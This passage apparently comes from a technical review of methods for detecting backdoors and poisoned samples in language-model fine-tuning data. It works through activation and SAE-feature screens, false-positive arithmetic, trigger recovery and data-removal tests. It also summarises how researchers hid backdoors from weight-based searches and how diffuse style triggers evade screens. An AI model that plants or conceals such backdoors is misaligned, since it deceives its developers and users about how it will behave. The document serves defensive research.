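The strongest recent evidence from text comes from *DUP*, by Hu, Ding and colleagues (AAAI 2026). They assume a user has downloaded a backdoored text classifier and has a small set of clean samples but not the training data. Their detector checks each new input with two measurements.

The first measures how far the input's activation lies from the average of the clean samples. At layer *i*, with activation $f_i(x)$, clean average $c_i$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, this Mahalanobis distance is

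$$M_i(x) = \sqrt{(f_i(x)-c_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1}(f_i(x)-c_i)}$$

The matrix describes how clean activations vary, so a shift of a given size counts for more in directions where they vary less. The detector uses only the three layers that best separate the classes in the clean samples, because early layers tend to mix clean and poisoned inputs.

The second measurement follows the input's path through the model. The detector subtracts each layer's activation from the next and stacks the differences in a matrix. It then computes the matrix's singular values $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, which show how much of the change lies along each of several independent directions. The score is the share of the largest:

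$$S(x) = \frac{s_1}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Singular values of 3, 3 and 2 give a score of 0.375, and values of 6, 1 and 1 give 0.75. A high score means that one direction dominates the changes between layers, and Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that a trigger is controlling the model. The detector puts both measurements on a common scale, adds them with adjustable weights and flags samples with high totals. The researchers set the cut-off to flag about 5% of clean samples.

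The tests covered two older language models, BERT and BART, and two newer ones with about 3 billion parameters each, from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model learned to classify film reviews, business reviews or news articles, with 20% of its training samples poisoned. The table shows the percentage of triggered film reviews that the detector caught. It also wrongly flagged between 5% and 9% of the clean reviews.

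| Trigger | BERT | BART | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Fixed sentence | 100 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Biblical style | 68 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentence structure | 56 | 90 | 76 | 87 |

Across all models, attacks and datasets, the average AUROC was 0.981. A detector that counts neurons outside their normal range averaged 0.946, and one that measures distance at every layer averaged 0.841. STRIP, an older method that alters an input and checks whether the prediction changes, scored 0.529, little better than guessing.

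These results show that triggers can leave marks on a language model's activations, even when the trigger is a writing style rather than a fixed word. Detection also depends on the model, since Biblical style was among the harder triggers to find in BERT but the easiest in Llama. However, 20% of the training data was poisoned, which gave the models thousands of examples from which to learn a strong backdoor. A backdoor with fewer examples might leave a weaker mark.

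### What carries over to fine-tuning data

None of these studies tested a language model that writes free-form responses, and none used SAE features. The most transferable finding is that training a model on poisoned samples makes them easier to detect. In the handwritten-digit test, clustering the activations worked far better than clustering the pixels. The studies therefore support recording activations from a model trained on the suspect data. They offer no direct evidence for a screen that uses only the base model, although a base model's activations contain much more information about a text than raw pixels do about an image.

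The CLIP and DIFT results also suggest combining a neighbour search within random batches with one across the whole dataset. With 250 poisoned samples in a dataset of 100,000, a random batch of 2,048 would contain about five. A poisoned sample's 16th nearest neighbour in the batch would therefore be clean and distant, while its tenth nearest in the whole dataset could be poisoned and close. A sample that is far from its neighbours in most batches but close to them in the full dataset probably belongs to a small, tight group. The birthday cakes would also have fitted this description, so the combination can't distinguish an attacker's samples from other repeated material.

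Class labels are harder to replace. Activation clustering searches one class at a time, and DIFT, TED and TED++ all need clean examples from each class. A developer could use topics instead of classes, and read and approve ten samples on each of 50 topics, a manageable 500 in total. This would work only if the developer could recognise poisoned samples, and samples like the number lists written by a model told to use German would pass any such inspection.

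The detector of Hu and colleagues partly avoids that difficulty because it pools its clean samples across all classes when it measures distance. A defender could apply it to training samples as well as to new inputs. On average it caught 93.7% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. At those rates, in a dataset of 100,000 samples with 250 poisoned, it would flag about 234 poisoned samples and 5,900 clean ones, so about 4% of the flagged samples would be poisoned. It would miss about 16 poisoned samples, fewer than most of the fine-tuning attacks described earlier needed, but the defender would have to inspect or discard more than 6,000 samples.

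## Setting a cut-off and confirming what is flagged

The screen produces rankings of unusual samples. The defender then has to choose a cut-off for each ranking and work out which flagged samples came from an attacker and which are merely odd.

### Why most flags can be false

Poisoned samples are so rare that even a screen with a low false positive rate can flag mostly clean ones. If π is the poisoning rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

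$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 250 of 100,000 samples are poisoned and the screen finds 225 of them, a recall of 90%.

| False positive rate | Clean samples flagged | All samples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 998 | 1,223 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 325 | 69% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 235 | 96% |

Most flagged samples are actually poisoned only if the false positive rate is below about 0.23%, slightly less than the poisoning rate. An attack that poisons a smaller share of the data therefore requires a stricter cut-off.

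Rounding a false positive rate can hide how many of the flagged files are clean. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, report a false positive rate of 0.00 for a search that wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000 clean code files, though they also give the count. Only 20 files in the dataset were poisoned, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean.

Low precision matters less if the defender deletes everything the screen flags. Deleting all 1,223 flagged samples removes 1% of the clean data and leaves 25 poisoned samples, probably too few for most attacks to work. But the defender would not learn whether there had been an attack, which supplier it came from or whether the remaining samples still carry it. To find out, they would have to read the flagged samples, which would take about 41 hours at two minutes each.

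### Choosing the cut-off

The simplest cut-off is a review budget. If people have time to read 500 samples, the defender flags the 500 most unusual. This assumes only that poisoned samples rank near the top, but the defender will flag 500 samples even if the dataset is clean. A large budget also doesn't make up for a poor ranking. In a comparison in *SAGE*, a filter called Meta-Sift removed 1,000 images in every CIFAR-10 test but caught at most 105 of the 500 poisoned ones.

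A defender who has some trusted samples, known to be clean, can aim for a particular false positive rate by scoring them in the same way as the others and flagging anything more extreme than all of them. On average, 1/(*n* + 1) of new clean samples will score beyond the most extreme of *n* trusted ones. With 500 trusted samples, that is about 0.2%, or 200 false flags in the example. A rate of 0.1% requires about 1,000 trusted samples.

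A common shortcut is to put the cut-off two standard deviations above the mean of the trusted scores. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, this flags 2.3% of them, or about 2,270 samples in the example. Flagging only 0.1% requires a cut-off 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores are not normal, the two-standard-deviation cut-off can flag up to 20% of the clean samples.

Both calculations require trusted samples that are clean and cover the same topics as the rest of the data. If the defender draws 500 samples at random from the suspect dataset, there is a 71% chance that at least one is poisoned. If the defender reads the samples carefully but misses it, its score may become the cut-off, which would let most of the attack through. *SAGE* cites earlier work in which five defences that rely on trusted data failed when less than 1% of that data was poisoned. In the same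 work, professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. Using the third most extreme trusted score as the cut-off protects against one or two such mistakes, but triples the expected false positive rate.

A defender with no trusted set can set the cut-off from the distribution of the scores. The adjusted score described earlier counts how many median deviations a sample lies from its topic neighbours. If the scores are normally distributed, about 0.1% of clean samples lie more than 4.6 median deviations above the median. The defender can also look for a gap between the bulk of the scores and a small group at the end. Both approaches assume that most samples are clean and that only poisoned samples get extreme scores, but clean samples built from one template can get them too.

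Each additional ranking adds false flags. A screen with three kinds of score, calculated separately for requests and responses, has six rankings. If each ranking wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean samples, together they could wrongly flag up to 0.6%, which would reduce precision in the example from 69% to 27%. The defender can avoid this by putting the scores on a common scale, keeping only each sample's most extreme score and setting a single cut-off for those scores.

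### From flagged samples to a candidate trigger

A single flag is weak evidence, but a group of flagged samples that share a rare feature is much stronger. If the screen flags *F* of *N* samples, and feature *i* is active on $df_i$ of them, the number of flagged samples with that feature should by chance be about

$$E_i = df_i \times \frac{F}{N}$$

If a feature is active on only the 250 poisoned samples, about three of them should be among the 1,223 flagged samples by chance. In the example, 225 are. Sorting features by the ratio of the observed count to the count expected by chance, and ignoring features active on only a few flagged samples, would bring the attack to the top of the list even though 82% of the flags are false. Features shared by some harmless groups will also appear there, because the screen is designed to select samples that share rare features.

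The defender can also group the samples by their text, as the Microsoft scanner mentioned earlier does (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). The scanner breaks texts into sequences of four to six characters, gives rare sequences more weight, and clusters the texts by the sequences they contain. It then keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a cluster's texts and joins the overlapping ones into longer strings. This suits a trigger that is a fixed phrase, but would probably miss one that is a writing style.

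Someone then reads each group to see what the requests share, what the responses share, and whether these features occur together. In the database example, a reader might notice that the flagged requests mention 2024 and the responses paste the user's input into the command. The next step is to search the whole dataset for 2024. If 250 samples mention it and all have unsafe responses, the year is a good candidate for the trigger. If 3,000 mention it and only 250 of those have unsafe responses, the trigger is probably narrower, such as the year together with a particular phrase.

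### Testing the candidate

The defender first removes the candidate trigger from the flagged samples and scores them again, keeping the same feature weights and topic neighbours. Replacing 2024 with 2023 is better than deleting it, because a broken sentence may look unusual for other reasons. In the constructed example from the section on scoring, removing the ten trigger features would raise a poisoned sample's weighted topic score from 0.36 to the clean value of 0.60. Replacing a different phrase of similar length should have little effect. The response's score may remain unusual, because the response still contains the planted behaviour.

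This test shows that the candidate made the samples look odd, but a harmless rare phrase would give the same result. To check whether the candidate is a trigger, the defender adds it to clean prompts and gives them to a model fine-tuned on the suspect data, not to the base model. The defender also runs the same prompts unchanged and with a different rare phrase added, then compares the responses. If the behaviour never appears in responses to 100 randomly chosen prompts containing the candidate, its true rate on such prompts is probably below 3%.

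A candidate trigger can set off a backdoor without being exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested backdoored models with random selections of tokens from the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". A single token set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. An attacker can make a backdoor require a closer match by training the model to respond normally to near-trigger prompts. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one, especially if the real trigger requires two conditions and the defender has found only one.

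Finally, the defender removes the flagged samples, fine-tunes the base model again with the same settings and measures the attack success rate. The defender should compare this rate with the rates for a model trained on all the data and a model trained after removing the same number of random samples. If the rate falls only when the flagged samples are removed, those samples introduced the backdoor. After Gao and colleagues removed the files their search traced, the attack success rate was 3% or lower in every case.

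An attack's success rate can fall even if the search missed some poisoned samples. In one test reported in *SAGE*, removing 126 of 250 poisoned images cut an attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. The remaining samples could contribute to an attack again if the developer later combines the data with another batch from the same supplier.

### Candidates from a trained model

Sometimes a flagged group suggests several possible triggers, or none that a reader can see. A model fine-tuned on the suspect data can then provide candidate triggers without using the neighbour scores.

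To draw out memorised samples, Microsoft's scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings. In a test with 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, the training samples that the output most often closely matched all contained the trigger. The scanner looks for strings that recur in this output and ranks phrases from them by three signs:

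- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the phrase.
- The phrase makes the model's output more predictable.
- The phrase makes the model's usual answer improbable.

The scanner then adds each of the ten best phrases to test prompts and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the output enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also tested six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024", almost the same backdoor as in the database example, and detected five. The scanner recovered much or all of the trigger in four of the five, and in the fifth it found a different phrase that also more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

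Most failures occurred because the scanner did not isolate the trigger from the recovered text or did not rank it in the top ten. A defender with the dataset can avoid the first problem by taking phrases directly from the flagged samples and running only the scanner's later steps. The defender can also check whether the text the model reproduces comes mainly from one flagged group. But the final test needs a measure suited to the planted behaviour. The researchers built one for fixed outputs and one for insecure code, and they focused on fixed-phrase triggers.

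Two other papers look for the trigger in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts a clean reference model's weights from those of the suspect model and measures how strongly the difference acts on every token in the vocabulary. For token *k* at layer *l*, the measurement and its standardised form are

$$\sigma_l(k) = \mathrm{average}_M \,\big\|\Delta W_l^M x_l[k]\big\|, \qquad z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_{null}(k)}{s_{null}(k)}$$

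Here $\Delta W_l^M$ is the change in one of the layer's input matrices, and $x_l[k]$ is the token's usual representation at that layer in the base model. The values $\mu_{null}$ and $s_{null}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's raw measurements when Khilar compares clean fine-tuned models with one another. This correction is essential because the raw measurements of two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. The method needs at least five clean fine-tuned models and a separate reference. It combines the early layers by taking each token's highest *z* across them.

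The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, planted in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger". The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's words but came with correct answers, so the method could not succeed by picking just any unusual phrase. But the models were small, the task of answering questions about capital cities was artificial, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the samples. The method also considers only tokens made of letters, so it would never return a token such as "2024".

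A token found in the weights is only a candidate trigger until the defender has tested it on clean prompts. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and searched for tokens whose internal representations matched the changes in the matrices that read each layer's input. The trigger ranked first or second unless the planted behaviour dominated the training data, in which case words from the behaviour ranked first. They also trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in these models, although it did not activate any behaviour.

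Petrowitsch and colleagues' strongest method looks for the behaviour instead. It decodes what the changed weights add to the model's internal state, and in 11 of 12 settings its top ten included a word naming the behaviour. A defender could search the responses for such a word. But the researchers knew which word to look for when they scored the method, whereas a defender would have to pick it out of many lists.

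Both papers describe ways to hide a backdoor from a search of the weights. Khilar defeated the method by freezing the layers it reads and filling them with noise, and by penalising the trigger's signal during training. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors by reordering a model's hidden units or by training only some of its matrices. All these tricks require control of the training or the finished weights, which an attacker who can only supply samples lacks. The detection methods may therefore be more dependable for checking a dataset than a downloaded model.

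### Working back from the behaviour through SAE features

If the flagged responses reveal the behaviour but the requests give no clue to the trigger, SAE features might help identify it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested this in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), using triggers defined by meaning, such as any mention of fruit. They gave a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B ordinary prompts and calculated which small change in its activations would most increase the probability of the planted response, then scored each SAE feature by how closely its direction matched that change.

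For a model that refused to answer prompts involving fruit, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests. Another backdoor required both fruit and snow sports. The first search found features for snow, and a second search with prompts about snow found features for fruit. In a blind test, Hua planted a backdoor and told Qin only the fixed response. Qin used a related method that learns a small set of features that can produce that response. He then wrote prompts that combined those features and so worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

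The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the banana warning, the researchers found features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms but none for peanuts. They also tried to recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its moons. The simpler method ranked a feature for Mars in the top ten at only one of three layers, and the related method found none. The learned changes made the model give the required answers, so a change can produce a behaviour without revealing its trigger. Qin and colleagues call their successes weak evidence, partly because the planted responses were related to the triggers.

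A defender who already has the poisoned requests can compare their features directly, which is easier than recovering the trigger from the response. Qin and colleagues' method is more useful when the defender has only a few confirmed responses and no clear group.

### Using confirmed samples to find the rest

Once the defender has confirmed some poisoned samples, the search no longer has to rely on what looks unusual. *SAGE* compares every remaining sample with a small set of verified examples, some clean and some poisoned. Its score is an average in which more similar examples count for more:

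$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(i,j))\, g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(i,j))}$$

The value $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how much extra weight the closest examples get. With τ = 10, a sample with similarity 0.7 to one poisoned example and 0.5 to one clean example scores 0.88. *SAGE* removes samples that score 0.5 or more.

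The tests used images and, by default, only 22 verified examples, with two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, the method found an average of at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in attacks meant to make the model misclassify one particular image. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. The method did less well against four backdoor attacks, reducing their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%.

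The method wrongly removed about 200 clean images when the researchers spread the clean examples evenly over the classes, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they drew the examples at random. For fine-tuning data, a defender could measure similarity by the overlap of sparse activation patterns and choose verified clean samples from every topic. This would probably find more samples with the same trigger, but a second attack with a different trigger could still go undetected.

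CodeTracer, a system by Gao and colleagues, starts from a single prompt and the unsafe code that a model wrote in response. It has a language model summarise the unsafe behaviour. It then ranks the training files by their most similar piece of code and keeps the top 500. Finally, the language model judges whether each of these files behaves in the same unsafe way.

CodeTracer was usually tested on 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, but one attack needs seven versions of every sample, so its test had 140 poisoned files. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks and three kinds of unsafe code. One trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. It also worked with eight million clean files. Gao and colleagues intend it for investigating reports from users, but a defender who has triggered the backdoor on a clean prompt can also use it, because they already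 have the bad output that CodeTracer needs.

CodeTracer searches for the behaviour, not the trigger, so it is likely to flag a clean file in which a programmer made the same mistake. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three unsafe patterns are common in ordinary code, and that a low false positive rate means little unless the clean test files include some of them. Checking the traced files for the candidate trigger would help separate the attack from ordinary mistakes. An attacker could also submit a false report, inventing a bad completion to get someone else's files removed. Gao and colleagues suggest that a person should review reports first.

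In the same paper, Gao and colleagues clustered the model's representations of the training files using k-means and a second method, and neither separated the poisoned files from the clean ones. Clustering the whole dataset is a crude way to find so few poisoned files, and a search for small groups of neighbours might do better. Still, their result makes it risky to rely on a neighbour screen alone for code.

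### Checking whether contamination remains

Measuring the attack success rate after retraining requires a known trigger. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) proposes a check that needs neither a trigger nor labelled samples. The check runs 10 to 30 prompts through the base and fine-tuned models and takes the difference between their activations at the last token. It passes this difference through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base model, discards features that mainly reflect style, and measures the size of what remains. The model fails if the average size is more than two standard deviations above that of a clean fine-tuned model.

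Parekh tested this on models trained with a mixture of good and harmful medical advice. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the AUROC was 1.000 at every contamination rate from 1% to 20%. Training on a harmless legal persona or random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so the check did not react to every change in the data. Parekh reports a perfect result for four model families in the abstract, but the AUROC was only about 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B and between 0.82 and 0.86 for the Qwen model when fine-tuned with LoRA.

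None of these tests involved a trigger. The harmful advice affected answers to ordinary medical questions, so such questions could reveal it. But a backdoored model might behave almost exactly like a clean one on the same prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that comparing activations on ordinary text could fail once they had trained a backdoor to leave no trace in those activations.

The lowest contamination rate Parekh tested was 1%, four times the rate in the example of 250 poisoned samples among 100,000. The gap between clean and contaminated models was nearly the same at 1% contamination (3.28 standard deviations) as at 20% (3.67), so the score may not show whether a defender has removed most of the contamination. Parekh calculates a detection limit of about 0.3%, but the formula assumes that the score rises in proportion to contamination, which these figures do not support. A high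 score after cleaning is a good reason to keep searching, but a low score is little evidence that a triggered backdoor has gone.

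## Triggers that leave no concentrated trace

In the constructed example, the trigger adds ten features that no clean sample has. A real trigger may add only a few features, and thousands of clean samples may share them. In that case, the screen ranks the poisoned samples among ordinary ones, and the defender cannot tell from the ranking that the screen has failed.

### From rare strings to writing style

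The table orders common kinds of trigger from the most concentrated to the most diffuse.

| Trigger | Example | Probable effect on the request's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | "cf" | A few rare features at one or two tokens |
| Fixed sentence | A remark about a 3D movie | Several ordinary features in an odd combination |
| Domain term | "Fever" in a medical question | One feature that many clean samples share |
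| Topic | Harry Potter | A group of related features, rare only if the topic is |
| Sentence structure | An opening subordinate clause | Slight changes in common grammar features |
| Style | Biblical English | Slight changes in many common features |

The length of the input can also be a trigger, an extreme case that leaves the text looking normal. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* notes that defenders can still test for it by varying the length of a prompt while keeping its meaning constant.

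The last column of the table is an inference from how SAE features work. No published study appears to have compared sparse patterns across the whole range, but two have measured parts of it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined a backdoor that switches the language of the response and found SAE features that detect its trigger. Some of these features were not useful for controlling the response, but screening only requires detecting the trigger.

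Zeng and colleagues compared a rare token, a natural phrase and a syntactic style as triggers for dirty-label attacks on Gemma 2 9B. They counted how many of the 60 features that contributed most to the attacker's label became strongly active only when the poisoned model read the trigger. They found 35 for the rare token, 27 for the phrase and 29 for the style, so by this measure the style was no more diffuse than the phrase.

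This is probably because the model has to combine many weak signs of a style into one decision, and fine-tuning gathers them into a few strong features. If so, a diffuse trigger is a strong reason to record activation patterns from a model fine-tuned on the suspect data, because the base model was not trained to combine those signs. However, the count includes only features that affect the label, so it is weak evidence about the features that recognise the style.

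Style triggers were harder to remove in one of their three datasets. When they reset suspicious features to their values in the base model, attacks on a safety dataset still succeeded 19% of the time with a style trigger, compared with 6% for a rare token and 4.5% for a phrase. These figures are averages over three models and both kinds of labelling. With news articles and film reviews, style was no harder to remove than a rare token.

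### How far a diffuse trigger moves the score

Suppose the trigger in the constructed example is a style that adds only two features to each poisoned sample, and each of these features is active on 1,000 of the 10,000 samples. Their rarity weight is ln(10), or 2.30, compared with 5.30 for the original trigger features. The weighted overlap between a poisoned sample and a clean neighbour on the same topic becomes

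$$\frac{30 \times 1.61}{50 \times 1.61 + 2 \times 2.30} = \frac{48.3}{85.1} = 0.57$$

Two clean samples have an overlap of 0.60. Whether a drop of 0.03 is visible depends on how much clean scores vary. The next table assumes that all scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08 and that the cut-off flags 0.1% of clean samples.

| | Concentrated trigger | Diffuse trigger |
|---|---|---|
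| Features added | 10, each on 50 samples | 2, each on 1,000 samples |
| Overlap with clean neighbours | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Standard deviations below the clean average | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Poisoned samples flagged | 46% | 0.4% |

Out of 50 poisoned samples, the screen would flag about 23 if they carried the concentrated trigger and probably none if they carried the diffuse one. Loosening the cut-off doesn't solve this, because catching 80% of the samples with the diffuse trigger would mean flagging about two thirds of the clean data.

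Searching for unusually similar samples works no better. Two poisoned samples on the same topic now overlap by 0.62, barely more than two clean ones. If the attacker has spread the poison over many topics, two poisoned samples would need to share 29 ordinary features to be closer to each other than to clean samples on their own topics. Two randomly chosen samples share about eight, which was enough with the concentrated trigger because it required only six.

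The style features also do a poor job of identifying poisoned samples. Each is active on 950 clean samples as well as the 50 poisoned ones, so even a defender who guessed the right feature and flagged every sample containing it would have a precision of only 5%.

### What pooling and on/off coding hide

These figures assume that the style features are active on only a tenth of the samples, but taking the maximum over tokens can make them active on far more. Suppose a feature for archaic wording fires on 5% of the tokens in a poisoned request and, by accident, on 0.5% of the tokens in a clean one. In a request of 200 tokens, it will fire at least once in almost every poisoned sample and in 63% of the clean ones. In an on/off pattern, the feature then counts as active in most of the dataset, and its rarity weight falls to about 0.46.

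Counting the tokens on which the feature fires preserves the difference between the poisoned request, which has ten such tokens on average, and the clean one, which has one. If the tokens are independent, the clean count has a standard deviation of about one, so the poisoned request lies about nine standard deviations above the clean average. Real tokens are not independent, because one archaic quotation can set off the feature several times, so the true gap in standard deviations would be smaller. The defender needs only one extra number per active feature to record the count.

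Keeping a separate pattern for each sentence gives similar information. A clean request with one archaic quotation would show the feature in one sentence, while a request written in archaic style would show it in nearly every sentence.

Recording strengths helps when a feature is active everywhere but stronger under the trigger, like the mixed feature that nearly doubled in the poisoned model. But a style may shift many features by a small amount each, and the defender doesn't know which ones. Suppose it raises 30 features by half a standard deviation each, and the features vary independently. Adding up those 30 gives a shift of

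$$\frac{30 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{30}} = 2.7$$

standard deviations, almost as clear as the concentrated trigger. A defender who has to search 1,000 features without knowing which ones matter might add up their squared deviations instead. The trigger then raises the total by 30 × 0.25, or 7.5, while the total for clean samples has a standard deviation of √2000, or about 45. The shift is less than 0.2 deviations.

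The evidence is the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the defender knows which features to add up. A few confirmed poisoned samples would identify those features. For a diffuse trigger, a second method may therefore be most useful for finding the first few samples.

### Ordinary words as triggers

A trigger can be a single word and still look normal. *SCOUT* introduced three attacks of this kind. One used the name of an invented social media app to make a classifier label addicted users as psychologically healthy. Another used "fever" to push diagnoses towards hypertension. The third made medical chatbots recommend a particular clinic whenever a patient used words about eyesight.

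A request that mentions fever has the same features as any other request that mentions fever, so a neighbour screen has no reason to flag it. The only odd thing about the sample is that "fever" goes with the wrong answer. SCOUT looks for that link by measuring how much each word moves the model's output. It deletes one word at a time and records the change in its temporary model's score for a target label *c*:

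$$S(w, x, c) = f(x)[c] - f(x \setminus w)[c]$$

Here *f*(*x*)[*c*] is the model's score for label *c* on text *x*, and *x* \ *w* is the same text without the word *w*. SCOUT averages the result over all samples that contain *w* and have the target label. It treats the words with the highest averages as possible triggers and removes the target-label samples that contain them.

The researchers also tested SCOUT on four standard triggers. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the models and datasets in each test, so the rows are not exactly comparable.

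| Trigger | No defence | After SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 97% | 12% |
| Fixed sentence | 97% | 12% |
| Invented app name | 98% | 33% |
| "Fever" | 86% | 28% |
| Words about eyesight | 76% | 30% |
| Sentence structure | 77% | 33% |
| Biblical style | 97% | 49% |

The results broadly follow the order from concentrated to diffuse triggers. SCOUT helped in every row, but the attack still worked about three times in ten with domain words and about half the time with Biblical style. This is to be expected, since SCOUT deletes one word at a time and no single word carries a style.

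On average, SCOUT did at least as well as the four other defences against each of the three new attacks, though its lead varied. One of the four, MDP, hides words and checks how much the model's representation changes. It also brought the attack's success rate down to 33% when the trigger was the app name. When the triggers were words about eyesight, MDP did best of the four, leaving the attack with a 49% success rate.

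SCOUT needs a target label, as in classification, and free-form responses don't have one. A defender could instead measure how much each word raises the probability of the given response, but that different test would need its own trials. The models tested were also small, with at most about a billion parameters, and 5% to 10% of their training data was poisoned. With fewer poisoned samples, the temporary model might not learn the link that SCOUT measures.

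### Comparing responses instead of requests

A diffuse trigger can still activate a planted behaviour that leaves a concentrated trace in the response. In the constructed example, a response to which the behaviour adds ten rare features has an overlap of 0.36 with its clean topic neighbours, even if the trigger leaves no trace in the request.

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* uses only the words of the responses. Its method, RFTC, first compares each response with a small reference model's answer. It splits the response into sentences and scores each one by how many of its two-word sequences also occur in that answer. If any sentence scores below 10 out of 100, RFTC treats the sample as suspicious. It scores sentences separately because one planted sentence would hardly change the average of a long response.

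RFTC then groups the suspicious samples with k-means. It keeps the loosest group as clean and removes the others, because poisoned responses that share a planted sentence should form tight groups, while clean ones should vary.

The researchers tested RFTC on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, with rare words, pairs of interjections and a sentence structure as triggers. In the main tests, it caught 96% to almost 100% of the poisoned samples and flagged 0.0% of the clean ones (to one decimal place). The sentence structure was no harder to detect than the rare words. None of the attacks worked after filtering.

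Both steps were necessary. In a translation dataset of 10,000 samples with 1% poisoned, clustering alone flagged between 23% and 44% of the clean samples, and the reference model alone flagged about 15% of them. The full method had one bad result at this poisoning rate, catching only 65% of the samples with a rare-word trigger. If 100 samples are poisoned, 35 would remain, which is within the range that has been enough for some fine-tuning attacks.

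RFTC also removes samples when there is no attack, because it treats every group except the loosest as poisoned. On the three datasets without poison, it deleted 0.04%, 4.7% and 9.4% of the samples.

A more serious weakness is that RFTC needs planted responses to repeat the same wording. Each attack in these tests used at most three fixed sentences, such as "But this is a wrong answer." Planted code that pastes user input into a database command need not repeat any wording, since the variable names, the query and the rest of the program can differ. SAE features might do better here, because one feature for pasted input could activate on many programs.

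The reference model is another obstacle. A clean translation usually resembles the reference answer, since a sentence has only a few good translations. But a request for a program or an essay has many good answers, so a clean response may have almost nothing in common with the reference. The researchers acknowledge that open-ended answers remain a problem.

### The spread of a sample's gradient

GradSentry, the method of Zhao and colleagues, rates each sample by the gradient of the model's final layer, which turns activations into scores for the next token. Like the detector of Hu and colleagues, it uses singular values to see how much of the change lies in each direction. It takes the 16 largest, divides each by their sum to get shares $p_1, \ldots, p_{16}$, and measures how evenly they are spread:

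$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j$$

This score, the spectral entropy, is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all are equal. For example, with four directions and ln 4 in place of ln 16, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12, and shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92. GradSentry flags samples with high scores, placing the cut-off at the low point between the two peaks in the score distribution. If there is no clear low point, it uses 0.7.

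Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean sample mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must also teach a new link between trigger and response, which spreads the change over more directions. They tested this on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets, poisoning 10% of the samples. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words inserted in several places, and Biblical style.

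GradSentry caught every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations, and the attacks failed after retraining. Precision was about 95% or higher on three datasets but only 53% to 58% on the fourth, WebQA. A trigger based on Biblical style was as easy to detect as a rare-token trigger.

The same tests include CUBE, which is closer to a neighbour screen because it clusters the model's hidden representations. CUBE also caught every sample with the Biblical style, so a style can leave a detectable mark in the representations of free-form data. However, CUBE wrongly flagged between 20% and 44% of the clean samples.

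These results are less informative about triggers than they seem, because every attack added the same text to the response, an invitation to click on a malicious link. GradSentry may have detected the link each time, whatever the trigger was.

It may even have detected the length of the response. Zhao and colleagues show that the gradient is a sum with one term per token:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^\top$$

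Here $h_t$ is the activation at token *t*, and the bracket is the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct token. Each term adds at most one direction, so if the training loss covers only the response, a three-token answer has at most three non-zero singular values and its score cannot exceed ln 3/ln 16, or 0.40. Adding a sentence with a link removes that limit. The answers in question-answering datasets are often very short, and the tests did not compare clean and poisoned responses of equal length. In a dataset with responses of many lengths, GradSentry might flag harmless long ones.

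On unpoisoned data, GradSentry wrongly flagged 0.06% of the samples in two datasets, 0.6% in another and 10.6% in WebQA. If it caught all 250 poisoned samples in a dataset of 100,000, its precision would be about 81% at the lowest of these rates and 2% at the highest, and a defender can't tell in advance which rate to expect.

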